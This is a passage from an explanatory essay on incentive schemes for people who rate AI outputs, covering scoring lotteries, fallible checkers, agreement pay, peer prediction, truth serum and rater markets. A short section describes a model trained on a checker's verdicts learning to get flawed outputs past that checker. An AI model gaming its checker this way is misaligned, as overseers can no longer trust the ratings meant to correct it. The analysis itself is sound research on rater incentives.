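All these rules depend on someone finding out whether the output was correct and showing the rater. Healy suspects that no strictly incentive compatible rule can do without this, and there is a simple reason to agree. If nobody will ever find out whether an output is correct, two raters can have the same expectations about everything the company will observe, even though one thinks the output is 40% likely to be correct and the other thinks 90%. Pay can depend only on their reports and on what the company observes, so any given report gives both raters the same chance of each payment. If they also have the same tastes, the best report for one is also best for the other, so no payment rule can give the first a strict reason to say 0.4 and the second a strict reason to say 0.9.

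The rater also has to trust the verdict. If she thinks the company will find an excuse to withhold her winnings on the bet one time in four, but will honour the lottery, she should report 0.3 when she believes 0.4. To earn this trust, Harrison and colleagues picked a participant to watch them fill the cage, fixed an envelope holding the ball that recorded the true number to the laboratory wall, and counted the balls in front of everyone at the end. A company could leave its answer key with an outside party before the rater bets.

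If the answer will be revealed in a year, the lottery should also pay in a year. Suppose a rater thinks her bet has a 40% chance of winning $20, but $20 next year is worth only $18 to her now. If the lottery paid immediately, she would trade her bet for a 36% chance of $20, and the company would mistake her preference for earlier payment for doubt about the output.

### When the checker makes mistakes

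Often the company can't establish whether an output is correct but can get an opinion from somebody else. Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct outputs and 40% of flawed ones, and the bet pays $20 if the checker approves. A rater who has seen a flaw believes that the output is correct with probability 0.4. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to hers, she expects approval with probability

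0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

Her best report is therefore 0.6. This is truthful if the company asked how likely the checker is to approve the output, but false if it asked how likely the output is to be correct. In the second case, answering honestly with 0.4 would cost her 40 cents on average. The company should ask about the event that determines her payment.

It can then work backwards. If the checker approves a share h of correct outputs and a share f of flawed ones, a rater with belief q reports a = f + (h − f)q, which gives

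q = (a − f)/(h − f).

Here that is (0.60 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.4. A rater who sees nothing wrong has a belief of 0.9 but reports 0.85, and the company recovers the 0.9 in the same way.

Healy describes a general theory of this kind of recovery, developed with Azrieli, Chambers and Lambert. Recovery requires more observations when there are more than two possible truths. In his example, a researcher thinks that a vaccine protects nobody, half of patients, or everybody. A researcher who is certain that it protects half and one who thinks it equally likely to protect everybody or nobody both expect a single patient to stay healthy with probability 50%. We can't distinguish them by their predictions for one patient, but we can by their predictions for two, because only the first researcher thinks that one patient might fall ill while the other stays healthy. Likewise, a company that wants to distinguish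 between correct outputs, outputs with minor errors and outputs with serious errors may need a bet on two independent checks.

Even with two possible truths, the conversion magnifies small errors. Dividing by 0.5 doubles them, so a rater who rounds 0.60 up to 0.65 appears to believe 0.5 instead of 0.4. The penalty for a wrong report also shrinks. Overstating her belief in the output by 0.2 raises her report on the checker by only 0.1, and costs her 10 cents instead of 40. Shifting her report towards the centre can also make her belief look further from the centre than it is. If she reports 0.55 instead of 0.60, the company will conclude that she believes 0.3.

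Without the error rates, the company can infer little about a rater's belief from a report of 0.6. The report implies a belief of 0.4 with the rates above, 0.57 if the checker approves only 20% of flawed outputs, and 0.2 if it approves 52.5%. The company could still rank outputs by their reports if the checker is more likely to approve correct outputs than flawed ones and its error rates are the same for every output. To estimate the rates, the company needs some outputs whose correctness it has established by other means.

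The relevant rates are the ones the rater believes. If she believes the company's published figures, the formula recovers her belief even if those figures are wrong. But if she sees the checker's verdicts, she will notice when it approves more often than she was told to expect, and she can earn more by changing her reports.

This becomes a serious problem if developers train a model on the checker's verdicts. Training rewards whatever wins approval, including flaws that the checker overlooks. Suppose that the model becomes better at getting flawed outputs past the checker, and that raters learn this from experience while the company keeps using the old rates. A rater who sees a flaw still believes that the output is correct with probability 0.4:

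| Share of flawed outputs the checker now approves | Her best report | Belief the company calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the rater answers truthfully, but the company concludes that she is certain an output is correct when she thinks it is probably wrong. Measuring the error rates again would reveal the problem but not solve it. If the checker approves 80% of flawed outputs, the company has to divide by 0.1 to calculate her belief, so rounding her report from 0.84 to 0.85 moves the result from 0.4 to 0.5. If it approves 90% of them, it approves correct and flawed outputs equally often, and every rater should report 0.9 whatever she has seen.

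Average error rates can mislead the company even before any such training. If a rater notices an invented citation and knows that the checker never opens the sources, she should expect the checker to approve this output, however accurate the checker is on others. The calculation is the same if a second rater replaces the checker, except that the second rater's verdict may also depend on how the company pays for it.

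## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

A company with nobody to check an output can ask a second rater about it. If the two raters agree, the company can treat their answer as confirmed, and it can pay, promote or dismiss raters according to how often they match. In the most basic scheme, simple agreement pay, a rater earns a bonus whenever her label matches a second rater's.

### How companies use agreement

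Toloka (2026), a firm that recruits people online to label data, pays them only after it or its customer accepts their work. Either may reject unusable work that falls short of a task's quality standards, and the worker then has seven days to object.

Toloka's 2023 guides for customers explain how to automate judgements of quality. One guide, *How to check Tolokers*, suggests giving the same task to, say, five people and assuming that an answer is correct if at least three choose it. The customer can then use each worker's share of matching answers to set that worker's skill level, access to tasks and rewards. Under one of the sample settings in another guide, *Majority vote*, a worker who has given at least three answers loses access to the project if fewer than 65% match the majority.

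Customers of Amazon Mechanical Turk could make payment depend on agreement between workers. Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*, written for a since-retired version of the software, describes a policy that approves or rejects work according to the share of a worker's answers that match the agreed ones. In the example, one of three workers writes "sweater" where the others write "coat", and another writes "green" where the others write "blue". Both score 66%, so a customer who required 70% would have rejected both workers' answers. Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* combines the same policy with known answers. Three workers each judge 20 photos, including five that the customer has already labelled, and a worker's answers count towards the consensus only if she gets at least four of the five right.

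Dataset builders mostly use agreement to decide which ratings to keep. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training reward models, about 1,000 people recruited through the labelling company Scale AI rated answers. Each answer received up to five ratings, and the builders kept the three that agreed most. They also dropped the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Together with other filtering, this removed about half of all ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also kept the three ratings that agreed most, and it excluded comparisons on which even those three were far apart, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. Keeping only the closest three ratings discards the rating of someone who notices something the other four raters miss.

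Such filtering can remove a lot of real disagreement. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters for each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a dataset whose builders dropped 15% of samples because raters could not reach a consensus. Toloka advises customers not to use majority vote for questions such as which of several images someone likes best.

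Agreement can also be used to select raters. For *HPSv3* (2025), a system that scores AI images, applicants had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs of images. Someone guessing at random would have about a 0.6% chance of passing. The builders then used only the pairs on which raters agreed with more than 95% confidence.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which set out to record differences in people's preferences, checked raters' reasons rather than their agreement. Raters had to justify 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors graded the justifications. The study removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its checks. Grading reasons costs more than counting matches, but a rater with an unusual opinion can pass.

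A bonus, a ban or a rejection gives a rater a reason to conform, but a filter does so only if she knows about it or expects to lose work because of it.

### What honesty earns

Two raters separately label the same output from the running example, and each earns $1 if their labels match. One rater sees a flaw. Her peer is as accurate as she is and makes mistakes independently of hers, so she should expect the peer to see "fine" with probability 0.60, as with the fallible checker.

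If the peer reports honestly, a first rater who sees a flaw earns 40 cents on average by writing "flawed" and 60 cents by writing "fine", so she does better by hiding the flaw. When she sees nothing wrong, she expects the peer to write "fine" with probability 0.85, so she earns 85 cents on average by writing "fine" and 15 cents by writing "flawed". She therefore earns the most by writing "fine" on everything, which she could do without looking at the outputs.

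Two honest raters judging the same 100 outputs would both write "fine" on 68, both write "flawed" on 8, and disagree on the other 24. At $1 per match, each would earn $76. If one of them switched to writing "fine" every time, she would earn $80. If both did, each would earn $100, the most possible, and the company would learn nothing about the outputs.

A rater who wants to match should flag an output only if she thinks her peer is more likely than not to flag it too. With this peer, she would have to believe that the output is correct with a probability below 0.2. Even certainty isn't enough if the flaw is hard to see. Here is what she earns on average when she knows that an output is flawed and her peer is honest:

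| Flaw | Raters who would notice it | Pay for "flawed" | Pay for "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | 95% | 95 cents | 5 cents |
| A sum that doesn't add up | 60% | 60 cents | 40 cents |
| An invented citation | 20% | 20 cents | 80 cents |

The scheme rewards her for reporting the garbled text, which almost anyone would have caught, and charges her 60 cents for reporting the citation. It discourages raters from reporting flaws that fewer than half of them notice, which are the flaws the company most needs a careful rater to catch.

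A high rate of agreement can mask the same problem. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI systems use what they remember about a person's preferences, two people judged whether each of 400 requests was answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six. They agreed on 391, or nearly 98%, but they never rejected the same request. If each had been paid a dollar per match, each of those nine rejections would have cost the person who made it a dollar.

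Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Two people who accept nearly everything would agree on about 98% of these requests by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. A payment rule can also correct for chance agreement, but simply paying raters when they agree doesn't.

### Betting on a peer's answer

The company could instead have the rater forecast her peer's answer and pay her with the probability BDM. The bet now pays $20 if the peer writes "fine". Reporting her true forecast is still her best strategy, whatever the peer's reason for writing it, because the proof holds for a bet on any event.

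This holds only if she can't influence her peer's answer. The peer should finish first, or at least never see the forecast, and the two should have no way to talk. If she could persuade her peer to write "fine", she could report 1 and be sure of winning.

An honest forecast of this kind is about the peer, and it reveals something about the output only if the peer's answer does. The rater's best forecast changes with what she expects the peer to do:

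| What she expects of her peer | Best forecast after "fine" | Best forecast after "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Hides half the flaws she sees | 0.925 | 0.80 |
| Always writes "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All six forecasts are truthful, but those in the last row give no information about the outputs. If the company wrongly assumes that the peer is honest and converts forecasts into beliefs with the formula for a fallible checker, it will read a forecast of 0.80 as a belief of 0.8, even though the rater thinks the output is probably flawed.

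Predicting other people's answers can work well when those people are trustworthy and know more than the predictor. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts in ten tasks. The researchers told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no financial incentive to be accurate. Lehmann points out that participants may have assumed the superforecasters' predictions were close to the truth and much better than their own. A rater has no such reason to defer to another rater on the same wage, especially about a flaw she thinks the other has missed.

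### Where dominance is lost

The company presumably wants labels as well as forecasts, and the peer whose answer settles the bet needs a reason to answer carefully. If the company pays her a flat fee, she may not look at the output. If it pays her for matching the first rater, her answer depends on what she expects the first rater to write, and the company may pay for the first rater's label by the same rule.

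A rater paid in this way has no dominant strategy. If she sees a flaw and her peer is honest, she should write "fine", which earns 60 cents instead of 40. If her peer writes "flawed" on everything, she should write "flawed", which earns the full dollar. If her peer has mixed up the two buttons and writes "fine" only on seeing a flaw, she should again write "flawed", which earns 60 cents. She can't choose well without guessing what her peer will do, and her peer has to guess what she will do.

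In BDM, the price is drawn at random regardless of the bid, so the buyer doesn't have to anticipate anyone else's strategy. This remained true when a forecast bet on somebody else's answer replaced the random price. When two raters are paid to match each other, however, each rater's best answer depends on the other's strategy. The most a company can then aim for is an equilibrium in which telling the truth is best for each rater as long as the other does too.

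Honest labelling isn't an equilibrium in the running example, because each rater would gain by hiding the flaws she sees. It is still an equilibrium for all raters to write "fine" on everything, or for all of them to write "flawed" on everything. These equilibria are uninformative because the labels would be the same whatever the raters saw. They are also the only equilibria of this game in which a rater is sure to lose by changing her strategy.

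### What matching can draw out

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) worked out what rules of this kind can elicit in general. They start from the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture, type words for it and score when they both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because she doubts that the other player knows woodcocks.

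Waggoner and Chen show that paying players when their answers match elicits common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two players if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If both players can tell dogs from other animals but only one can recognise a dachshund, only "dog" can be common knowledge. For any question, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that their common knowledge supports, and either would lose by changing her answer alone.

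In the running example, neither rater can be sure what the other saw, since every combination of signals is possible. The only information they share is that 80% of outputs are correct. Based on that alone, "fine" is the more likely verdict on any output, so in the theorem's equilibrium both raters write "fine" every time.

Waggoner and Chen prove that, when nobody can check the answers, no payment rule can guarantee an equilibrium in which players reveal more than common knowledge and each would lose by deviating. Their proof uses a case in which one player knows a great deal and the others know nothing. The others' reports can't vary with the truth, so the informed player is in the same position as a rater betting on an output that nobody will check. A rule can guarantee such an equilibrium only if its designer assumes something about what raters know, such as that when one rater receives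 a signal, another is more likely to receive a similar one.

Uninformative equilibria are nearly as hard to avoid. If all the other raters choose their answers without regard to what they have seen, a rater's own signal can't help her predict them, so she may as well ignore it too. Waggoner and Chen prove that this holds for practically every payment rule for answers that nobody can check. A designer can still try to make such equilibria less profitable than honesty. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan list three properties that a payment rule for RLHF raters should have, one of which is a condition on uninformed equilibria. They propose a rule and hope to prove that it has all three.

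It may seem that two people who both know the right answer would at least agree on it. But Waggoner and Chen have an example in which they don't, and it carries over to ratings. Outputs come in three kinds:

| Kind of output | Share of outputs | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawed | 40% | Recognises it | Can't tell it from B |
| B: correct | 35% | Can't tell it from C | Can't tell it from A |
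| C: correct | 25% | Can't tell it from B | Recognises it |

Ann always knows whether an output is correct, because the two kinds she can't tell apart, B and C, are both correct. When Ben can't tell A from B, he thinks the output is flawed with probability 0.40/0.75, or about 53%, so his honest verdict is "flawed". When Ann sees a correct output, the chance that it is of kind B is 0.35/0.60, or about 58%, so she expects Ben to write "flawed" and writes it too. She therefore writes "flawed" on everything, and once Ben works this out, so does he. Neither of them labels any output "correct", although 60% of outputs are correct and both raters know that those of kind C are.

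Raters who answer on a numerical scale can avoid this particular trap. If each states an average and loses money in proportion to the square of the distance between their answers, Waggoner and Chen prove that the same back-and-forth reasoning leads to the average that common knowledge supports. In the running example, that figure is 0.8 for every output. The raters get there in steps:

| How far the rater thinks ahead | Report after "fine" | Report after "flawed" |
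|---|---|---|
| States her own belief | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Predicts a peer who does that | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Predicts a peer who predicts her | 0.806 | 0.775 |

Each step cuts the distance between the two reports to a quarter of what it was. Few people will take many of these steps, so real reports would probably keep some information, and outputs that seemed flawed would still get lower scores. But the company couldn't tell how many steps a given rater had taken. A report of 0.7 could come from a rater who thinks an output is probably flawed, or from one who is fairly confident in it and states her belief.

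### Do incentives to think about peers improve ratings?

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared several social and financial incentives in an experiment on an online labour market. The workers did a content analysis, answering questions about material they had to read and interpret. Overall, they did better than chance, but their performance depended heavily on how difficult the task was.

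Accuracy improved when the researchers both asked workers to think ahead about their peers' answers and gave them a financial incentive. The other treatments generally had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every treatment, so a company that focuses only on its bonus scheme may overlook something that affects quality more.

This is some of the best evidence for involving peers, but it isn't clear why involving them worked. A worker who thinks about how others will answer may read the question more carefully or drop an eccentric interpretation. Either would raise accuracy where most people can find the answer, but wouldn't help with the invented citation, because a rater who thinks about how others will judge it will expect them to miss it.

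Lehmann describes a less encouraging study by Court and colleagues, in which people forecast how much money films would make in Australia and earned more for being close to the median forecast. They did better than random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions, where the researchers compared their forecasts with the actual outcomes. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, and participants may not have understood how the payment worked, so the comparison is weak evidence about the incentives.

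People may also be more honest under agreement pay than the theory implies because they misjudge one another. Lehmann mentions the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume wrongly that most people share one's own belief. In the running example, a rater who sees a flaw should expect her peer to flag it 40% of the time. If she thinks the chance is above 50%, she will expect to earn more by reporting the flaw, and will report it. A company that relies on this mistake should expect it to wear off if raters can see how often they match.

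### When agreement pay is good enough

Agreement pay needs no answer key, works for outputs that nobody can verify and is easy to explain. Waggoner and Chen add that its designer doesn't have to assume anything about what raters know, and that it works with almost any kind of answer. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) note that practitioners often prefer majority voting to more elaborate ways of combining answers because it is simple. The main expense is a second rating, which many companies buy anyway.

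It is also good at catching people who click at random. Consider a company that gives each output in the running example to five raters and, like Toloka's sample rule, bans anyone whose labels match the majority less than 65% of the time. If the other four raters are honest and the company counts ten outputs, the results are:

| Rater | Average match with the majority | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
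| Looks and reports honestly | 86% | 96% |
| Clicks at random | 55% | 27% |
| Writes "fine" without looking | 90% | 99% |

The rule removes nearly three quarters of the random clickers and few honest raters, but the rater who never looks at the outputs gets the highest match rate. If the company based bonuses on these match rates, it would pay her more than her honest colleagues, and they might stop looking too.

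Toloka's guide describes a version of this problem in which workers choose at least three of twenty categories for an image or report that the image didn't load. Honest workers will rarely pick exactly the same categories, so most complete matches will be on "not displayed". Those answers could be correct, or they could come from workers rushing through the task. Toloka advises splitting such tasks into simpler ones or using questions with known answers.

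Honesty can be an equilibrium if most raters see the truth. If the raters in the running example caught 75% of flawed outputs instead of 60%, with no more false alarms, a rater who saw a flaw would earn 52 cents on average by reporting it and 48 by hiding it. If they still caught only 60% but half the outputs in the batch were flawed, she would earn 53 cents by reporting the flaw and 47 by hiding it. A company could arrange such a batch by adding outputs it suspected were bad. But the advantage of honesty is small in both cases, and raters who all wrote "fine" would still earn a dollar every time.

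So paying for agreement is reasonable when raters are asked whether a picture contains a dog or an answer is in the right language, since nearly everyone who looks will see the same thing, but it is a bad way to pay people to search for invented citations. For subjective comparisons, Liu and colleagues propose monitoring whether a rater is consistent with herself instead of whether she agrees with others. This avoids penalizing people with unusual tastes, but a rater who writes "fine" on everything is also consistent. Toloka suggests combining majority vote with control tasks, which are questions whose answers the customer already knows, to ban cheats while staying within a fixed budget for checking. A rater who writes "fine" without looking will fail the control tasks if they include enough flawed outputs.

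## Designing peer payments under which honesty is an equilibrium

If raters are paid simply for agreeing with a peer, a rater who sees a flaw hides it because her peer will probably write "fine". But seeing the flaw still raises her estimate of the chance that her peer will flag the output, say from 20% to 40%. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use this change. They pay for agreement beyond what anyone would have expected without looking, so a match on a rare answer pays more than a match on a common one.

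### Scoring the forecast behind a label

The name "peer prediction" comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004). The rater reports only "fine" or "flawed". The company assumes her report is honest and calculates how likely her peer is to give each rating. It then uses a proper scoring rule to compare that forecast with the peer's actual rating, and pays her as if she had made the forecast herself.

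One of the rules they list is quadratic. It takes twice the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual label, and subtracts the sum of the squares of both probabilities. In the running example, "fine" stands for a forecast that the peer will write "fine" with probability 0.85, and "flawed" for one of 0.60. If a point is worth a dollar, the payments are:

| Rater's label | Peer writes "fine" | Peer writes "flawed" |
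|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | $0.955 | −$0.445 |
| "Flawed" | $0.68 | $0.28 |

A rater whose peer is honest earns an average of 52 cents if she reports a flaw she sees and 39.5 cents if she hides it. If she sees no flaw, she earns an average of 74.5 cents by writing "fine" and 62 cents by writing "flawed". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and raters don't have to calculate probabilities themselves if they trust the company to do so correctly.

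However, the company has to know how common flaws are and how often raters notice them. Under the quadratic rule, a rater does best to choose the label whose forecast is closer to her own, so here she should write "flawed" only if she thinks her peer has more than a 27.5% chance of flagging the output. Suppose the AI improves until 95% of its outputs are correct, and the raters notice but the company doesn't update its table. A rater who sees a flaw now expects her peer to flag the output only 22% of the time, so she hides it. She should also hide the invented citation that only 20% of raters would notice. The quadratic rule is still better than simple agreement pay, under which she should hide any flaw that fewer than half of her peers would catch.

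Miller and colleagues also show how to pay for effort. Multiplying every payment by the same number keeps honesty the best policy and increases the reward for looking at the output, but the number may have to be large. A rater who writes "fine" without looking earns 67.5 cents on average, only 2.5 cents less than an honest one. If looking takes 50 cents' worth of her time, the company has to multiply the payments by 20. It can subtract a fixed amount from every payment to keep the average cost down, but a rater who writes "fine" will still receive $28 less when her peer disagrees than when her peer agrees.

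The old uninformative equilibrium also remains. If everyone writes "fine", each rater earns 95.5 cents per output, compared with an average of 70 cents when everyone is honest.

### Asking raters what others will say

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks the raters for these figures, so the company does not need to know them. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of raters will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the raters predicted.

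*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank and colleagues, 2017) writes out the formula. The score for an answer is log(x/y), where x is the share of raters who gave it and y is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A second term rewards accurate predictions. If a large number of honest raters judge the same output in the running example, the scores for each label are:

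| Output | Label | Share who write it | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "Flawed" | 60% | 27% | +0.80 |
| Flawed | "Fine" | 40% | 69% | −0.54 |
| Correct | "Flawed" | 10% | 17% | −0.50 |
| Correct | "Fine" | 90% | 82% | +0.09 |

A rater who sees a flaw thinks the output is correct with probability 0.4, so she expects to score 0.28 by writing "flawed" and −0.29 by writing "fine".

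Prelec's rule can reward her for reporting the invented citation even when most raters miss it. Suppose the 20% who notice it predict that 20% of raters will flag the output, and everyone else predicts 15%. The average prediction is then about 16%. Since 20% actually flag it, "flawed" scores 0.23 and "fine" scores −0.05. Prelec stresses that honesty gives the best expected score even to people who believe they are in the minority.

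The drawback is that many people have to rate the same output. Lehmann points out that a prediction of one in 16 can't be compared with the actual share unless at least 16 people answer. Later versions work with as few as two or three raters, but their rules are more complicated. Raters can still collude by agreeing to write "fine" on everything and predict that everyone will. If the two terms have equal weight, the raters' scores on an output always add up to zero, so the group earns as much by colluding as by being honest, without having to examine the output.

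### A market in raters' answers

In *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, Baillon (2017) replaced the stated prediction with a trade at a random price, an idea he took from BDM. The asset pays one cent for each percent of raters who write "flawed", so it pays 30 cents if 30% of them do. A rater who has seen a flaw expects it to pay 40 cents, and one who has seen nothing wrong expects 15 cents. At any price in between, the first rater wants to buy the asset and the second wants to sell it.

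Each rater writes her label before she knows the price. The company then draws a price between $0 and $1, offers to sell the asset to those who wrote "flawed", and offers to buy it from those who wrote "fine". A seller doesn't need to own the asset, because she receives the price and later pays whatever the asset turns out to be worth. The company trades with one group only if most of the other group also want to trade at that price. If raters are honest, trades happen only at prices between 15 and 40 cents.

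Without that condition, lying would pay more than honesty. A rater who had seen a flaw and expected the asset to pay 40 cents could write "fine" and sell it at prices between 40 cents and $1. She would gain 18 cents on average, compared with 8 cents from writing "flawed" and buying at prices below 40 cents. With the condition, lying earns her nothing, because she would sell only above 40 cents, and nobody who wrote "flawed" wants to buy at those prices. Writing "flawed" earns her (0.40 − 0.15)²/2, or about 3 cents. If the company already knew what raters expected, it could set the price at 27.5 cents, and each honest rater would gain 12.5 cents on average.

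The 40 cents is her reservation price, as in BDM, but the asset is worth that much only if other raters report honestly. Honesty is therefore a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in Baillon's market, not a dominant strategy.

The market removes the simplest kind of collusion. If everyone writes "fine", there are no buyers, so nobody trades or earns anything. Raters could still swap the meanings of the two labels, but Baillon doubts they could coordinate on this when the true answer is the first that comes to mind.

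Baillon first assumes infinitely many raters, then adapts the market for groups as small as four. Each rater's asset depends on the labels of three others, and the company cancels her trade if those three agree. In the running example, three honest raters would agree on 64% of outputs, so the company would cancel that share of trades.

The market also handles only questions with two possible answers, and it assumes that raters who give the same answer have similar expectations about how everyone else will answer. Baillon notes that a mixture of experts and non-experts can violate this assumption. An expert who spots the invented citation might expect only 20% of raters to flag the output. She would gain 2 cents on average by writing "fine" and selling at prices between 20 and 40 cents, but only about a tenth of a cent by writing "flawed" and buying at prices between 15 and 20 cents, so she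 hides the flaw.

Baillon and Xu describe a simpler bet. In their example, a customer bets on whether the call-centre employee she spoke to has a higher or lower satisfaction rate than another employee chosen at random. A rater could similarly bet on whether an output will get more or fewer flags than another output. If there are many honest raters, a rater who has seen a flaw thinks the output has a 48% chance of getting more flags than the other and an 8% chance of getting fewer. In the remaining cases, both outputs are good or both are bad. For a rater who has seen nothing wrong, the chances are 8% and 18%. The first rater should therefore bet on more flags and the second on fewer, and the company doesn't need to find a suitable price.

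Raters can also trade one after another. Miller and colleagues warn that paying each rater according to the next one's report can unravel. The last rater has no reason to be honest because nobody follows her, so the rater before her can't rely on her report, and so on back to the first. In the self-resolving prediction market that Lehmann describes, no rater knows she is last, because the market has a fixed probability of closing after each trade. The asset pays its closing price. Srinivasan and colleagues, who designed the market, prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium, so each trader again needs to expect the others to be honest.

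### Comparing agreement on different outputs

Raters usually judge many outputs, so the company can use the others to measure how much agreement to expect. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced a payment of this kind in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to more than two answers in a version called correlated agreement. In the two-answer version, a rater earns $1 if her label matches her peer's label for the same output, and loses $1 if it matches her peer's label for a different output.

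If the peer is honest, the average payments in the running example are:

| Rater sees | Rater writes | Match on the same output | Match on a different output | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | "Flawed" | 40% | 20% | +$0.20 |
| A flaw | "Fine" | 60% | 80% | −$0.20 |
| Nothing wrong | "Fine" | 85% | 80% | +$0.05 |
| Nothing wrong | "Flawed" | 15% | 20% | −$0.05 |

An honest rater earns an average of 8 cents per output. If everyone writes "fine", their answers match just as often on different outputs as on the same one, so they earn nothing. The company has to be right that when one rater sees a flaw, another is more likely than usual to see one too, but it doesn't need to know any of the percentages in the table.

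A rater who finds the invented citation now breaks even by reporting it, because her peer would flag this output 20% of the time, the same rate as for other outputs. She gains by reporting any flaw that her peers would notice more than 20% of the time, but she still does better by hiding a more obscure one.

Researchers use two terms for how well such rules resist collusion. A rule is "strongly truthful" if no other equilibrium pays more than honesty. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) explains that a rule is "informed truthful" if honesty is an equilibrium and pays more than any equilibrium in which raters ignore what they have seen. That paper's own rule divides the bonus for a match by the square root of an index of the answer's popularity. Both definitions cover only strategies that turn the signal in the model into a report,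 so they don't rule out collusion based on other things raters can see.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

Suppose that half of the outputs are long, and that length has nothing to do with quality. If all the raters write "fine" on long outputs and "flawed" on short ones, they match every time on the same output and half the time on different outputs, so each earns $1 − $0.50 = 50 cents on average. Honest raters earn 8 cents. Reporting length is also an equilibrium. A rater who switches to honesty while her peers report length matches them as often on different outputs as on the same one, so she earns nothing on average.

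Raters can arrive at this without meeting. If a share s of them already report length, an honest rater can expect 8(1 − s) cents per output and one who reports length 50s cents. Reporting length pays more once s exceeds about 14%. If checking an output properly costs 3 cents more than glancing at its length, the threshold falls to about 9%. Some raters may start reporting length without intending to collude, since users in *PRISM-X* already tended to prefer longer replies.

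This scheme would fail in Baillon's market, because raters who report length without error all give the same answer and nobody trades. Raters could still profit from reporting a cue they judge less accurately. Suppose half the outputs sound confident, and each rater judges this correctly 90% of the time. If a rater thinks an output sounds confident, she expects 82% of the others to agree, and if she thinks it doesn't, she expects 18% of them to say it does. If all the raters report confidence instead of quality, each can expect to gain 0.64²/2, or about 20 cents, compared with 3 cents for honesty.

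In each case, the payment depends on how much raters agree, and they agree more about length and tone than about correctness. A company could balance the lengths of correct and flawed outputs, but it would first need to know which outputs were flawed.

### Comparisons between answers

The multi-task payment assumes that all outputs are alike before anyone looks at them. This doesn't suit comparisons, because the answers depend on one another. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C, for example, will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases payment on this dependence.

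Suppose a rater says that answer A is better than answer B. The company brings in a third answer, C, and has one peer compare C with B and another compare C with A. The rater earns $1 if the first peer prefers C to B and loses $1 if the second prefers C to A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If the peers make no mistakes and every ranking with A above B is equally likely, C beats B two times in three and A one time in three. The rater then earns 33 cents on average by reporting honestly and loses 33 cents on average by reporting the opposite.

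Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays raters more. Their theorem requires that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often. The Bradley–Terry model described earlier meets this condition. The company may have to buy more comparisons to complete the triangles, up to six times as many in the paper's construction.

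This payment can also reward raters for judging by length. If each rater compares any two answers correctly 80% of the time, honest raters earn 12 cents on average. Raters who always choose the longer answer earn the full 33 cents because they never contradict one another. Length puts the answers in a perfectly consistent order, which earns the same payment as a perfectly consistent order based on quality.

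*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes back to paying raters for plain agreement, but on rankings. A rater gains a point for each pair of answers that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses one for each pair they put in opposite orders. If she ranks three answers A, B, C and her peer ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so she scores 1.

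Plain agreement works better here because neither answer is more likely to be preferred before anyone reads them, so a rater who thinks A is better than B has no reason to expect her peer to choose B. The paper's condition is that each rater is more likely to see any two answers in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee then holds even if raters don't report everything they notice, whereas many earlier rules can fail when raters know more than the form covers. But the invented citation breaks the condition if it makes a bad answer look well researched. Most raters will then prefer that answer, and a rater who checks the source should expect most others to disagree with her.

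All the raters could also give the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the answers appear. The paper's remedy is to shuffle and rephrase the answers separately for each rater. Shuffling would stop raters from always favouring the first answer, but they could still favour the longest unless the rephrasing also made the answers equally long without changing their quality.

Manyika and colleagues propose a rule, Acyclic Peer Agreement, for such comparisons. Their model covers a rater's effort as well as her honesty, and "effort competitiveness" is one of the three properties they hope to prove. Until they prove these properties, a company has more reason to rely on the other two designs.

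### Bonuses and thresholds

The calculations so far assume that a rater wants the highest average score. That may not be true if the company pays a bonus above a certain score or rehires only its top scorers. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* how such arrangements can undo the incentive to be honest.

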